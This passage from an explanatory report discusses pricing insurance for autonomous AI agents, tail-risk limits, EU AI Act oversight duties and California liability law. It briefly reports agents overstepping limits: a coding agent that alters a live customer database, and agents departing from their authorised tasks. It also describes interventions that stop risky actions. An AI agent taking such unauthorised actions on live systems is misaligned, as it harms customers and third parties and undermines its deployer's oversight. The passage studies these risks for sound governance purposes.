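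θ is a markup on the expected loss, and λ determines how much the insurer charges for the risk of very large losses. In the study's worked example, an agent repairs some code and then alters a live customer database. Eight of its ten actions only read, test or check something. The method estimates a 22% chance of losing $29,200, which gives an expected loss of $6,453. With a markup of 5%, a λ of 0.3 and a $50 fee, the premium is $12,324, nearly twice the expected loss. A control based on the same scores would stop the agent just before it altered the database.

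In a simulation of 25,000 jobs, this method had an average pricing error of $569, compared with $17,700 when every customer of a product paid the same premium. Flat pricing overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 a job. If those customers left, the insurer would have to raise the premium for the riskier ones who stayed.

In 1,000 real records of coding agents' work, better pricing did not reduce the largest losses, because a premium only moves a loss to somebody else. Stepping in before risky actions cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, to about $3,100. This required intervention in only 18.8% of jobs, while a panel of AI reviewers flagged 51.3% for similar protection. These results support reviewing an action when the expected saving exceeds the cost of the review, rather than reviewing everything by default.

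The researchers calculated the dollar figures from their own rules, not from insurance claims, and used public incidents as a guide to the scale of losses. An expert accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which suggests the rules are reasonable but doesn't confirm the amounts. The real records also come mostly from programming. The results are better evidence for how to compare policies than for what any company should pay.

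The method applies only to agents with a defined role, limited permissions and a history of comparable jobs. The study excludes agents that explore freely or create new goals, because an insurer would have nothing to compare them with. Agents with the widest autonomy and authority are therefore the hardest to insure.

### Losses that an average leaves out

A test based on average loss works well for frequent, affordable mistakes, but a deployment can pass it and still eventually ruin its owner. Suppose an agent saves a company $10,000 a month but has a 1% chance each month of causing a $500,000 loss. The expected loss is $5,000 a month, half of what the agent saves, so the deployment passes. But over five years, there is a 45% chance of at least one such loss. If the company has only $150,000, that loss would bankrupt it, and it would never receive the later savings that make the average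 positive.

The company may not count the whole loss. It can lose no more than the $150,000 it has, so its own expected loss is $1,500 a month. The other $350,000 falls on customers, suppliers or others the agent harmed. Legal liability gives a company a reason to avoid harming others, but a weaker one when the harm exceeds what the company could pay.

Insurance only partly solves this problem. An insurer pays claims only up to the policy limit, so the premium doesn't reflect losses above it. With a $1 million limit, the insurer pays the same for a $1 million accident as for a $50 million one. The premium would therefore give the company little reason to prevent the larger accident.

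Insurers also struggle with faults that affect many customers at once. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* shows that adding customers doesn't remove this risk, so it recommends exclusions, coverage limits, reinsurance or public support. In its simulations, premiums with a λ of 0.3 covered claims and administration in only 24% of periods. Raising λ to 1 increased this to 80%, but fewer customers could afford the higher premiums. The simulated insurer had no outside capital, which a real one would have.

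Money cannot adequately compensate for some harms to outsiders, such as a death. A company that uses average loss to decide whether to risk such harms is weighing its own savings against injuries to people who had no say. The worst possible loss therefore needs its own limit, whatever the average is. When the people at risk are outside the company, a regulator or another body that represents them should help set that limit.

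### What the law requires of the deployer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* summarises it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, guard against relying too much on the system, interpret its outputs, and intervene or override it. They generally don't have to approve each action. Article 14 mainly governs how the provider designs the system, while Article 26 requires the deploying organisation to assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority.

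These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date is for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in regulated products. Paying suppliers doesn't appear to be on the list, so the owner of an agent that does only that may have no duty under Article 14, however much the agent is allowed to spend.

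Yao explains that a California law, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability for harm solely by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The law doesn't settle how courts should divide responsibility between the user and the developer. Yao proposes that courts use the interaction log to find where the agent departed from its authorised task. If courts do this, a company with no record of what it authorised its agent to do will find it hard to show that the agent exceeded its authority.
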